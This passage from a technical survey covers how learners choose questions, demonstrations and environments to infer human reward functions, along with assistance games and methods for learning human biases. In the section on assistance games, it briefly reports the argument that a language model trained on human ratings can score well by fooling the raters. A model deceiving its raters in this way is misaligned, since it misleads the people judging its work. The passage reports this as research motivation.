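The learner starts with a probability for each reward function it considers, as in Bayesian IRL. It scores every question it could ask by how much it expects to learn from the answer, asks the one with the highest score, and updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule. It then scores the questions again using the new probabilities. A "question" can be a choice between two journeys, a request for a demonstration, a change to the environment or an ordinary sentence.

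### Comparing two journeys

People can find it hard to demonstrate what they want, for instance if they have to steer a robot arm with many joints, and hard to put a number on it. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, asked only which of two journeys a person preferred. The usual model of such answers is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

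R(A) is the total reward of journey A. This is the noisy rationality model with two options and β set to 1, so the probability of each choice depends only on the difference between the two rewards.

Suppose a navigation app assigns equal probability to two hypotheses about the first commuter. Under one, she values a drive on the fast road one unit more than a drive on the scenic road, and under the other, one unit less. The app could ask which road she prefers for a single drive, or for both legs of a round trip, which doubles the gap to two units. It could also ask whether she would rather take the fast road out and the scenic road back, or the reverse, but she would be indifferent under either hypothesis.

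| Question | Chance of the first answer if she prefers the fast road | Chance of the first answer if she prefers the scenic road | Volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast or scenic, one drive? | 73% | 27% | 0.5 | 0.16 bits |
| Fast or scenic, both ways? | 88% | 12% | 0.5 | 0.47 bits |
| Fast out and scenic back, or the reverse? | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0 bits |

Sadigh and colleagues choose the question that removes the most volume. To compute this, the learner multiplies the probability of each reward function by the chance of the observed answer under that function. The volume removed is the total probability lost before the learner rescales the rest to add up to one. If the commuter answers "fast" to the round-trip question, the two probabilities of 0.5 shrink to 0.44 and 0.06, which removes half the total. Any answer to the last question shrinks both from 0.5 to 0.25,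 which also removes half the total. But rescaling returns both to 0.5, so the app learns nothing from that answer.

Information gain avoids this problem by subtracting the person's own uncertainty:

information gain = H(answer) − the average of H(answer | R)

H is entropy, measured in bits because the logarithms are base 2. One bit is enough to settle which of two equally likely hypotheses is true. The first term measures how unsure the learner is about what the person will say. The second measures how unpredictable her answer would remain if the learner knew her reward function. For the round-trip question, these are 1 bit and 0.53 bits, a difference of 0.47 bits. For the last question, both are 1 bit, so the difference is zero.

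Volume removal can even rank the empty question above a good one. Suppose a fourth question gets the answer "yes" 99 per cent of the time under one hypothesis and 20 per cent under the other. It has the highest information gain of the four, 0.57 bits, but volume removal ranks it last because it removes a volume of only 0.48 on average.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, prove that a choice between identical options always maximises volume removal. They conclude that the method works in practice only because the search for the best question tends to stop at another that happens to be informative. Even then, the options may be too similar to tell apart. In their example, a household robot has to learn how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second seems equally likely. Volume removal has the robot split the range in half by asking whether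 the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. Information gain instead favours questions whose answer the robot can't predict but the person can give with confidence.

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal in four simulated tasks, including driving and tossing objects into baskets, using 100 randomly drawn reward functions. Learning was faster with information gain in all four tasks, and the simulated users gave fewer wrong answers, especially early on. People who tried both rules also found the information gain questions easier. The simulated users answered according to the learner's own model, so the simulations show how well the rules work when that model is correct. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), which combines comparisons with demonstrations, found the same advantage over volume removal.

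Their method also lets a person answer "about equal". With their setting for the smallest difference a person can notice, someone choosing between two options that differ by one unit picks the better one 50 per cent of the time, picks the worse one 12 per cent of the time, and says "about equal" the other 38 per cent. Simulated users made fewer wrong choices when they could answer "about equal".

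Each question takes up someone's time, so the learner can also subtract a penalty from the information gain and stop when no question scores above zero. If the penalty is 0.2 bits, the app should ask about the round trip but not about the single drive.

The best series of questions is usually too hard to compute, so these learners choose greedily, looking only one question ahead. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this loses little information if the questions come from a finite list. For example, a greedy learner can get 90 per cent as much information as the best possible series would give if it asks about 2.3 times as many questions.

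### How many comparisons does this save?

Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, counted the queries needed to tune an assistive device, such as an exoskeleton, to its wearer's preferences. Each simulated wearer tried a new setting and compared it with the previous one. The learner started without the wearer's reward function or a model of how each setting would affect the eight outcomes that the reward depended on. It had to learn enough to predict 90 per cent of the wearer's preferences between new pairs of outcomes.

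Choosing settings at random took 958 queries on average, information gain took 563, and a rule called Boundary Lookahead took 413. Boundary Lookahead scores a query by how much the result should reduce uncertainty about other settings, especially ones the wearer might like about as much as the current one. At two minutes a query, it would save about 18 hours per person compared with random choice. Most of the queries went into separating near ties, and when Park and Collins left the closest pairs out of the test, Boundary Lookahead needed only about 50.

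Information gain lost its advantage as the number of outcomes grew, and with the most outcomes it needed more queries than random choice. Park and Collins suggest that it favoured queries about outcomes far from any data, where the reward functions disagreed but none was reliable. They also found that leaving out an outcome the wearer cared about increased errors sharply, while including an irrelevant one did only modest harm.

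Other rules for choosing questions suit other aims. *APReL* (2021), a software library for this kind of learning, offers five. One, based on regret, is designed to find the person's best option without trying to learn the whole reward function.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on such comparisons, usually makes little use of active learning. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained programs on people's choices between short stretches of behaviour. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) calls this an influential shift. Park and Collins say the standard procedure is to collect preferences first and then fit a reward to them, so earlier answers do not determine later questions.

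Erskine and colleagues find relatively little work on choosing the questions for such training. In their simulations, a program that already had a reward to learn from also asked a crowd of trainers whether the actions it was least sure about were right or wrong. Some trainers were unreliable or even hostile, so the program estimated how far to trust each one. It learned faster in most tasks, which included three simple games and controlling blood sugar in simulated patients with type 1 diabetes.

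### Asking for demonstrations

A learner can also ask a person to show what she would do in a particular situation. In driving, for example, this helps with dangerous situations that rarely come up. A driver may also find it more natural to drive for a few minutes in a simulator than to label hundreds of snapshots with the right action.

The problem with volume removal also arises when a learner predicts which demonstration will be useful. Under a 2023 rule by Sehee Kweon and colleagues, the learner requests journeys through states where the person's next action is hardest to predict. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues tested this rule in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), using a small grid with a "jail", a square with no way out. Every action in jail has the same result, so a noisily rational person acts at random there, and her next action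 stays unpredictable however often the learner observes her. The learner requested demonstrations from the jail every time and learned nothing useful. With either of two rules based on information gain, it found the best policy within ten demonstrations in all sixteen runs.

Reward-EIG selects questions to gain the most information about the reward function, which suits someone who wants to know what a person values. PAC-EIG selects them to learn where the machine's current policy might be making serious mistakes. If the commuter certainly prefers the fast road to a muddy track, a machine using Reward-EIG might still ask how much she dislikes mud, but one using PAC-EIG won't.

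PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". A policy meets this standard if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its expected reward is within ε of the best possible. Bajgar and colleagues prove that PAC-EIG will get there, in three steps:

1. If no policy meets the standard yet, there is at least one state where the machine has a real chance of making a significant mistake.
2. A person with a reward that makes the machine's action a mistake would behave differently in that state from one with a reward that makes it right, so watching her there yields at least some minimum amount of information.
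3. The learner starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it can collect that minimum only a limited number of times before it meets the standard.

This is the first such guarantee for active IRL with a person who sometimes makes mistakes. It assumes that she is noisily rational and that the learner knows her β. The limit on the number of queries is extremely loose. In one experiment, on a grid of 100 squares with two possible starting points, a version of the rule that gives more weight to frequently visited squares met the standard with ε and δ at 0.1 after 50 queries. For a grid that size with four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, the formula for the unweighted rule gives a limit of about 1.5 trillion queries.

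The weighted rule clearly beat the others on that grid because it ignored squares that the machine would rarely visit. On a smaller grid where the machine could start anywhere, both aims gave similar results, and an older rule that targets states with a high risk of large losses did about as well.

### Choosing the environment

Some questions about people's preferences are easier to answer by changing their circumstances and observing what they do than by asking them. Observing another morning before June would give no information about why the second commuter takes the scenic road. If the scenery and sleep explanations start out equally likely, observing the first morning in June gives 0.16 bits, as much as the question about one drive. If June changes her sleep so little that the two explanations' predictions differ by only 2 percentage points, a morning gives less than a thousandth of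 a bit.

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that observes the same person in many tasks. Her reward in each task combines a known reward for that task, such as parking the car, with a hidden reward that applies in every task, such as consideration for pedestrians. If the learner can choose the tasks, it can find the hidden reward by binary search. In the paper's example, at each place the person can either stay or move to a reference place worth zero. The learner adds a known bonus or penalty for staying, sees whether she stays, and halves the range of possible values for that place.

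Each demonstration covers every place, so the number of tasks does not grow with the number of places. If the hidden rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven tasks are enough to find each one to within 0.01, whereas Amin and Singh's earlier procedure needed roughly twenty environments for 100 places. The method still assumes that the demonstrator optimises perfectly and reveals her full behaviour, and that the learner can set any task.

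They also consider a learner that can't choose its tasks. It proposes a policy for each task, and the person shows it the best policy whenever its proposal falls short by more than ε. The learner keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, that contains all the rewards still possible, and acts on the one at the centre. Each correction rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the learner draws a smaller one around the rest. With ten unknown numbers, each mistake shrinks the volume by at least 4 per cent. The maximum number of mistakes grows roughly with the square of the number of unknowns, even if an opponent picks the tasks. The learner may never identify the reward, because the same task might come up every day, but in that case it only needs to repeat what the person showed it.

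Real choices usually lie between these extremes. A robotics laboratory might have a fixed set of objects and surfaces that it can easily rearrange, while each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. Under Cao and colleagues' theorem, two sufficiently different environments are generally enough, but the theorem doesn't specify which ones to use or how to cope with few demonstrations. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a method. The learner first cycles through all the available environments until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then picks the environment expected to give the most information about the most uncertain parts of the reward. After this warm-up, the guaranteed error falls roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations, however many environments are available.

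In simulations with 100 random mazes, a version without the warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to match a learner that took the mazes in turn and used 100. The version with the warm-up took about 60 to catch up with it. The number of demonstrations saved depends on how much the environments differ. Choosing between environments made no difference when they all revealed the same things about the reward.

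The learner often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. A noisily rational walker in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that she has no preference among the squares she can still reach. But if no available environment reveals a particular part of the reward, more demonstrations in those environments will not teach the learner about it, and the learner may fail in a new environment where that part matters.

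### Asking in words

A language model can ask open questions and decide that a question isn't worth asking. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, base this decision on the value of information, which is how much better the assistant expects to do after hearing the answer.

A question can provide information without improving a decision. Suppose the app has to choose one road for the first commuter, with even odds on whether the fast road is worth one unit more or one unit less than the scenic road. Either choice gains her nothing on average. If the app asks the round-trip question first, it will be right 88 per cent of the time, and the expected gain rises to 0.38 units. Now suppose she answers "fast". Asking again would give another 0.21 bits, but a second "fast" would confirm the app's choice and "scenic"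 would only bring the odds back to even. The second question is therefore worth nothing for this decision, since neither answer would give the app a reason to change roads.

REVOIR keeps a few guesses about what the user wants, written in ordinary language, and a language model scores how well each fits the conversation. To evaluate a question, REVOIR simulates how the user would answer if each guess were true, updates the scores, and estimates how good its next action would be. It asks the question only if the estimated improvement over acting without asking exceeds the penalty for asking.

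They tested REVOIR on household tasks in which a simulated user has preferences the assistant doesn't know. REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about 6 percentage points better than an assistant that always asked. When users could easily correct a mistake, REVOIR often rated acting at once as highly as asking. General-purpose reasoning models adapted less well and asked fewer questions the more they reasoned.

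A language model simulated the users in these tests. REVOIR's model of the user differed from the simulator, which makes the tests more realistic than if the two had matched, but they still don't show how well REVOIR would infer real people's preferences.

### When the person knows she is teaching

A person who knows that a machine is learning from her may act differently from someone who thinks nobody is watching. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out that making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make it. A good teacher would stop to show where the spare coffee is.

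"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" models preference learning as a game between a human and a robot. Both act in the same environment and receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what that reward is. The robot always aims to increase her reward, and it uses what it learns about her preferences to do so. If it learns that she wants coffee, it doesn't start wanting coffee for itself.

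"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives an example in which a woman wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she thinks only of her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that θ is somewhere below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, her turn is worth only 1, but the robot concludes that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore lowers the value of her own turn by 0.02 but raises the value of the robot's by 4.1.

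If she prefers staples, two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ), and one of each followed by 50 of each is worth 51. She should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. Someone who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. Ordinary IRL assumes that she ignores the robot, so an experienced user has a reason to break that assumption.

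Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated people guiding a robot around a grid, with 500 random reward functions. A person acting only for herself went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A person who was teaching visited several good areas, and the robot then did better on its own. Teaching worked best when the robot's model treated her actions as moderately noisy. The robot learned nothing when the model treated them as random, and it learned less when the model treated them as perfect, because too many reward functions then predicted the same path.

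The robot benefits from staying uncertain until it has good evidence. Suppose θ is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. If the robot guesses 0.2 and makes 90 staples, they are worth either 72 or 18 units to her, an average of 45. If it allows for both possibilities, it makes 50 of each, which are worth 50 units to her whatever θ is. If it can ask first and get a reliable answer, it can make something worth 72 units in either case, so the answer is worth 22 units. A robot already sure of its guess would see no reason to ask.

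These results describe the best the pair could do if they agreed on a strategy in advance, but real people and robots can't easily make such an agreement. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that what the robot should conclude from a move depends on the human's whole policy, including what she would have done with a different goal. If the robot mistakes an action meant to teach it for an ordinary one, or the reverse, it may draw the wrong conclusion.

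### Solving the game at scale

Such games, now usually called assistance games, are hard to solve. A plan for the human must specify an action for every reward she might have. With two actions and ten possible rewards, there are 1,024 plans to consider at each step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) used the fact that the human knows her reward to reduce the computation by an exponential factor in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method also allows for people who aren't perfectly rational. In the larger games the method could solve, the human taught the robot, and the robot interpreted her actions as teaching.

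Earlier experiments had fewer than twenty possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, developed an assistant that helps a player build a house in the block-building game Minecraft without knowing which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs the player wants. An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method learned to build almost nothing, because wrong guesses about the design reduced its reward. In AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts the rewards and what the player will do next, and a separate search procedure uses these predictions to choose the assistant's moves.

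A simulated player working alone took about 200 building actions and completed 71 per cent of the house. With AssistanceZero, the player took 158 actions and the pair completed 80 per cent. The assistant built about a quarter of the design. It also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the player broke one block, it removed the other blocks at that height.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose assistance games as a replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback in training language models. A model trained on people's ratings can score well by fooling them, and ratings of single replies discourage it from asking what the person meant. In an assistance game, the score depends on what the person wants, so deceiving them brings no benefit and asking can raise the score. This removes the incentive to deceive only if the training uses the right reward. The Minecraft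 simulator had a record of each player's design, but nobody has such a record of what users of a language model want.

Researchers have also begun to prove guarantees for repeated games. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a human and an assistant to each learn near-optimal strategies. It measures success against a fixed fraction of the reward that the best pair of strategies in hindsight would have earned.

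### Answers come from an unknown planner

All these methods need a behavioural model to predict how a person with a given reward would answer. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy of this model limits their approach, and Laidlaw and colleagues warn that an assistant with a poor model of people could serve them badly. As Christiano pointed out, answers are also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to them.

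The Bradley–Terry model makes a strong assumption of this kind. It predicts that the first commuter will pick the road she likes less 27 per cent of the time if the app asks about one drive, but only once in 22,000 times if it asks about ten drives. An app that used this model would always ask about longer periods. But she might answer both questions equally carelessly, and the app would then give far too much weight to her answer about the ten drives.

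If an app has the wrong model of how someone answers, questions that look more informative also make it confident sooner. If she prefers the fast road but always says "scenic" because she thinks a sensible person would, ten answers to the round-trip question will take the app from even odds to nearly 500 million to one in favour of the wrong hypothesis.

The model also determines which questions the app asks, so the app may not ask the ones that would reveal the model's faults. If the commuter says "scenic" on Sunday evening and "fast" on Monday morning, that suggests her answers depend on when the app asks. But if the model ignores the time of day, the app scores a question the same at both times, so nothing in the scoring ensures that it asks at both.

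## Simulations in which the learner must discover the person's errors

Nobody can infer both a person's reward and her planner from her behaviour alone, so researchers have looked for extra assumptions that would make it possible. They usually test these assumptions on simulated people. A researcher writes a program with a known reward function and a deliberate flaw, such as planning only three steps ahead, and records what it does. The researcher then gives the learner the record but not the reward function, and checks how closely the reward it infers matches the true one.

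Nobody could run this check on real people. As *Human irrationality* points out, experimenters would first have to work out a person's true preferences from her behaviour or her answers. If they misunderstood her biases, they would mark the method's wrong inferences as right without knowing it. Real people also have many biases at once, and experimenters can't switch them on and off. A simulation can therefore show that a method works on people with a particular bias, but it can't show that anyone has that bias.

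### When the learner already knows the flaw

*Human irrationality* simulates people with flaws by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time. For example, an optimist overestimates the chance of good outcomes, and a short-sighted person ignores everything beyond a few steps. The researchers told the learner exactly which flaw each simulated person had. They used 20 random environments, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions.

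Seven of the eight kinds of flaw had at least one setting that made the reward easier to infer than perfectly rational behaviour did. Many other settings made inference harder, so a typical mistake may not help.

A person's flaws can help a learner infer their reward, because a perfectly rational person may behave identically under very different rewards. In one small grid, a rational walker always took a detour to the larger of two rewards, whether the smaller one was worth 0 or 1. A short-sighted walker went for the smaller one whenever it was worth anything. In a driving simulator with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so her behaviour provided less than 0.01 of the 2 bits needed to identify her reward. A driver who planned three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and her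 behaviour provided about 1 bit.

We can't tell from the second commuter's record whether she likes the scenery or wants to sleep well. If we knew that she never thought beyond the present drive, we could conclude that she likes the scenery, because someone who cared only about sleep but ignored tomorrow would pick a road at random. But if we were wrong about her short-sightedness, we might conclude that she likes the scenery when she doesn't care about it.

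A learner that assumed noisy rationality instead of the person's real flaw sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. Roughly correct knowledge of the flaw was often enough to do better. A learner that knew a person was short-sighted usually beat one that assumed noisy rationality, even if it was wrong about the person's planning horizon. The choice of flaw is a normative assumption, because a researcher who calls the walker short-sighted has already decided that heading for the smaller reward is a mistake.

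### Learning a false belief from known goals

A learner can also try to discover the person's errors for itself. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) considers people who plan well but have false beliefs about what their actions do. If someone presses the left arrow because she thinks it moves her up, an observer may conclude that she wants to go left.

In their method, the learner first observes her performing tasks with known rewards, and searches for beliefs about the transition probabilities that would make her actions nearly optimal. It then assumes that she has the same beliefs in tasks with unknown rewards, and applies maximum causal entropy IRL. The known tasks need to have different targets, because with a single task the learner could explain anything she did by supposing she believes that every action leads straight to the target.

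Reddy and colleagues tested the method on a grid of 49 squares with an artificial user who had mixed up the four direction buttons. IRL recovered her rewards when it used the learned beliefs, but standard IRL, which assumed that she knew what the buttons did, failed. Estimating beliefs and rewards at the same time worked better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. Another artificial user believed that moving objects have no inertia, so she kept overshooting her target. The learner correctly identified this belief from 1,000 demonstrations for each of 49 targets.

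They also tried the method on twelve people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. The researchers treated the goal they had set as the known reward. The learner found that the players' actions would have made more sense in a slower game. An assistant used this to infer where each player was trying to go and adjusted the controls to take the spacecraft there. Players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. These results are only indirect evidence that the learner had identified the players' beliefs. The assistance also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30 per cent, which may have made the game easier whatever the players believed.

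The method avoids the impossibility result by assuming that a person makes only errors of fact. This assumption could fit a commuter who underestimates the traffic, but not one who knows the traffic well and regrets rushing.

### Learning the whole planner

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner without assuming what kind of flaw it has. They modelled it as a neural network that takes a maze and a reward function and produces a policy. The network's layers imitate the steps of a planning calculation, but it learns the details from data. The network is differentiable, so the learner can compute how a small change in the reward would change the predicted behaviour, and use this to work backwards from a policy to a reward.

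They assume that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. That assumption alone doesn't distinguish someone who maximises a reward from someone who minimises its negative, so they add one of two normative assumptions. In the first, the learner knows the person's rewards in 7,000 mazes. It trains a network to plan as she does in those mazes, then uses the network to infer her rewards in 1,000 others. In the second, the learner assumes she is close to optimal. It trains the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusts the network and its estimate of her rewards together to fit her behaviour.

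The mazes were 14 squares by 14, with seven rewards or penalties. The six artificial people were a perfect planner, two hyperbolic discounters, a short-sighted planner, and two planners who misjudged how reliably their moves would work, one overconfident and one underconfident. Each also had a noisy version. The scores below are the share of the maximum true reward that a perfect planner would earn by acting on the inferred reward, averaged over the six people.

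| Planner used by the learner | People without noise | People with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimality | 87% | 47% |
| Network that assumes noisy rationality | 75% | 85% |
| Network trained on known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network that starts near optimal and adjusts | 87% | 86% |
| Network that starts from scratch | 3% | 3% |
| Exact calculation for a near-optimal person | 96% | 48% |

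The two learned planners that used a normative assumption had the best averages because they coped with both noisy and noise-free people. For noise-free people, they did no better than a network that assumed optimality, and the exact calculation beat all the networks. Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's imprecision hurt performance more than learning the biases improved it. For noisy people, though, the exact calculation did much worse than the learned planners, so its precision helped only when its assumption about noise was roughly right.

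The network that started from scratch, which had neither normative assumption, best predicted what people would do when the walls moved but the rewards stayed the same. It predicted 72 per cent of the perfect planner's moves, compared with 60 to 64 per cent for the other networks. Yet acting on the rewards it inferred earned almost nothing. The exact calculation predicted only 26 per cent of the same planner's moves, but acting on its inferred rewards earned 98 per cent of the maximum. Many squares have several equally good moves, which lowers all the prediction scores. Even so, the results support Christiano's argument that accurate predictions don't show that a learner has correctly separated what a person wants from her mistakes.

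### Going straight from behaviour to reward

A learner with enough known rewards may not need a planner. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network to predict the reward directly from behaviour. For each training task, the network is given some behaviour and the true reward in a sample of situations. The researchers prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, the prediction approaches the average of the rewards that could have produced the behaviour, weighted by their probability. In the mazes designed by Shah's team, the network scored close to the maximum for every artificial person.

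They also tested it on a simulated robot arm. In one test, the demonstrator moved the arm in circles around the mirror image of the target. A robot trained on the inferred reward covered 93 per cent of the distance to the real target on average, compared with 96 per cent for a robot trained on the true reward. Robots trained with standard imitation methods ended up further from the target than they had started. In another test, the demonstrator only reached towards the place where an object should go, without picking anything up. The robot trained on the inferred reward covered 82 per cent of the distance, compared with 90 per cent for one trained on the true reward.

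The learner needed a lot of labelled data for this, and trained on 1,280 tasks with 10,000 reward labels each. With 80 tasks and 100 labels each, the robot covered 50 per cent of the distance when it had to reach the mirrored target, and 2 per cent when it also had to pick up and place an object. If the labels did not cover part of the environment, the robot sometimes exploited places where the inferred reward was too high.

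Schwarzer and colleagues assume that the labels are right and that behaviour relates to reward in new tasks as it did in training. A learner trained only on people who circle the mirror image of the target would send the robot to the wrong side if someone circled the target itself.

### Several imperfect demonstrators

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) replaces reward labels with a declared limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best policy. The learner keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within their limit.

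Suppose the rewards of the first commuter's two roads add up to 1, and we assume she loses at most 0.1 a day on average. She takes the fast road 80 per cent of the time. The fast road could be better by up to 0.5, which she would lose on 20 per cent of days. But the scenic road could also be better, by up to 0.125, which she would lose on 80 per cent of days, so the limit alone doesn't tell us which road she prefers. To choose among the remaining rewards, the learner picks the one under which the demonstrators most outperform a baseline assumed to be worse, such as someone who acts at random. Here it would infer that the fast road is better by 0.5, because that is the largest gap the limit allows.

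The method is more useful when demonstrators make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues tested it on a grid of 400 squares with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. They measured the error in the inferred reward as how far the truly best policy fell short of the best possible score under that reward. The error fell from 0.39 with one demonstrator to 0.04 with twenty, although nobody had demonstrated the best policy. With maximum entropy IRL, which favours common behaviour, it fell only from 0.56 to 0.55.

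They also trained a small language model on arithmetic problems, using five demonstrators who each knew one of five calculation tools. The learned model ranked a fully correct answer above a nearly correct one 64 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 per cent with all five. Maximum entropy IRL averaged 32 per cent, which is worse than chance.

In these tests, the researchers knew the true reward, so they could check that the limits were reasonable. If the limits are unknown, they suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance. But measuring performance requires an independent idea of what the person wants. Saying that the commuter loses at most 0.1 a day is a normative assumption about how sensible she is.

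### A person who is still learning

Some errors disappear with experience. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study these errors with proofs instead of simulations. They first assume only that a person's average loss, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. An observer who keeps guessing that the person's latest choice is the best one will then do almost as well as the person does. But there may be no way to tell how the person values the other options, as with a perfect optimiser.

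The observer can learn more if she is noisily rational about her current estimates of the rewards, and these estimates converge on the truth. The observer can then count her choices and use the exponential formula to work out the gaps in value. Suppose a newcomer to the town picks a road at random for 20 days and then takes the fast road 80 per cent of the time. With β at 1, the true gap is 1.39. The observer would typically infer a gap of about 1.05 after 100 days and 1.30 after 400, because the early random choices make up less of the record over time.

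When choices affect later states, this method does not resolve the ambiguity from potential shaping. It also assumes that experience leads people towards what they really want. Under this assumption, a smoker who tried a few cigarettes and settled into smoking a pack a day would have discovered her preference.

### Where known rewards could come from

In a simulation, the researcher writes the reward function. With real people, the closest substitute is to assign a task, as Reddy's team did with Lunar Lander. But a player may want to enjoy herself or finish early as well as land safely. A learner that treats the instructions as her whole reward will mistake actions that serve these other goals for errors.

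The errors people make in an assigned task may also differ from those they make elsewhere. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks because they use different rules of thumb. For example, how someone misjudges gravity in a game may tell us little about how she chooses a road.

Schwarzer and colleagues suggest estimating rewards from occasional ratings, comparisons or facial expressions, but leave this as an open problem. Like answers to questions, these signals would need their own behavioural model, because a commuter who smiles on the scenic road may be enjoying the view or a joke on the radio.

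Assigned tasks could still help with errors of fact. Suppose we offer the first commuter money for reaching the office by nine on several rainy mornings, and she keeps leaving too late. If the payment is large enough that she clearly wants it, she probably underestimates how much rain slows the traffic. Her late arrivals on other wet days are then weaker evidence that she doesn't care about punctuality. But the payment wouldn't help us decide whether her Sunday wish for a calm drive or her Monday rush better represents what she wants, because it gives her a new reason to arrive early.

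## Experiments with human participants

In experiments with real people, the true reward function isn't known as it is in a simulation, so experimenters need another way to evaluate the learner. Some assign participants a goal and check whether the learner infers it. Others check how well the learner predicts a participant's later choices, or ask participants what they thought of the experience. A method can do better on any of these measures without inferring more accurately what a person wants.

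### Recovering a goal that the experimenter assigned

Someone teaching a robot arm to carry a mug of coffee across a cluttered table can't attend to everything at once. She may carefully keep the mug upright and away from a laptop, but pay little attention to how close it comes to another person. Her demonstrations may then lead the robot to the wrong conclusion about that distance. If the robot starts asking questions with this belief, it wastes the first few on correcting the error.

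Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, try to prevent this by sorting the task's features into three groups. The robot keeps what it learned about the features she handled carefully, discards what it seemed to learn about the ones she neglected, and assumes that irrelevant features, such as the distance to an apple, hardly matter. It is then most uncertain about the neglected features, so it asks about those when it chooses questions by information gain. It also tells her which feature it is unsure about and asks her to focus on that feature when she compares two movements.

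In simulations of two tabletop scenes, the researchers scored each method by the true reward of the movements it ranked highest. The new starting beliefs beat the standard ones by 13 per cent after five questions and 11 per cent after ten, averaged over 20 combinations of scene and neglected features. The largest gain was 30.8 per cent, after four questions in a scene where the simulated person had neglected two features. The explanations had mixed results. When only one feature was unclear, telling the simulated person to consider nothing else improved the estimates at first but later made them worse, because her answers no longer showed how she would trade that feature off against the others.

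Twelve people then tried the old and new starting beliefs, each with and without explanations. The researchers told them to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from both the laptop and the person. In each condition, they answered ten questions for each of two tasks. The new starting beliefs and the explanations both brought the learned reward closer to the assigned one, and each made the other more effective. Explanations also reduced the average reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. But participants showed no clear preference among the four versions. Some disliked having to focus on one feature, and one wasn't sure how much weight to give it against the rest.

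These effects were clear with only twelve participants, but the robot's task was easier than it would be in a real kitchen. A program supplied the imperfect demonstrations, and the researchers told the robot which features were unclear. The participants were also told exactly what goal to convey, so the study measures how efficiently people can communicate an assigned goal. Their own preferences might be vaguer or harder to put into practice.

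*CRED* (2026) tests another way of choosing questions and judges success in the same way in its user study. Participants read instructions that defined the "correct" reward, then compared pairs of robot movements. For a few participants, the learned reward was far from the correct one, and *CRED* suggests that they may not have followed the instructions. Participants who answered according to their own opinions about how the robot should move would have produced the same result.

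### Do people know what drives their choices?

Much of this inference would be unnecessary if people could report what matters to them. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can do this for email. Their 16 scenarios covered every combination of four factors: whether the email was urgent, whether the reply would take much effort, whether the sender was important, and whether the request was routine. Fifty people who regularly handle email at work each made 15 choices between two scenarios, picking the one where they would rather have an AI draft the reply. Afterwards they ranked the four factors by importance.

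On average, participants ranked urgency first, but it had almost no correlation with their choices, while the effort of writing the reply had a correlation of 0.60. The researchers then tried to predict the choices using different weights for the four factors. Weights based on the participants' rankings, with 40 per cent on urgency, predicted 57.7 per cent of choices correctly. Equal weights predicted 58.9 per cent. Weights based on the choices, with no weight on urgency, predicted 61.3 per cent.

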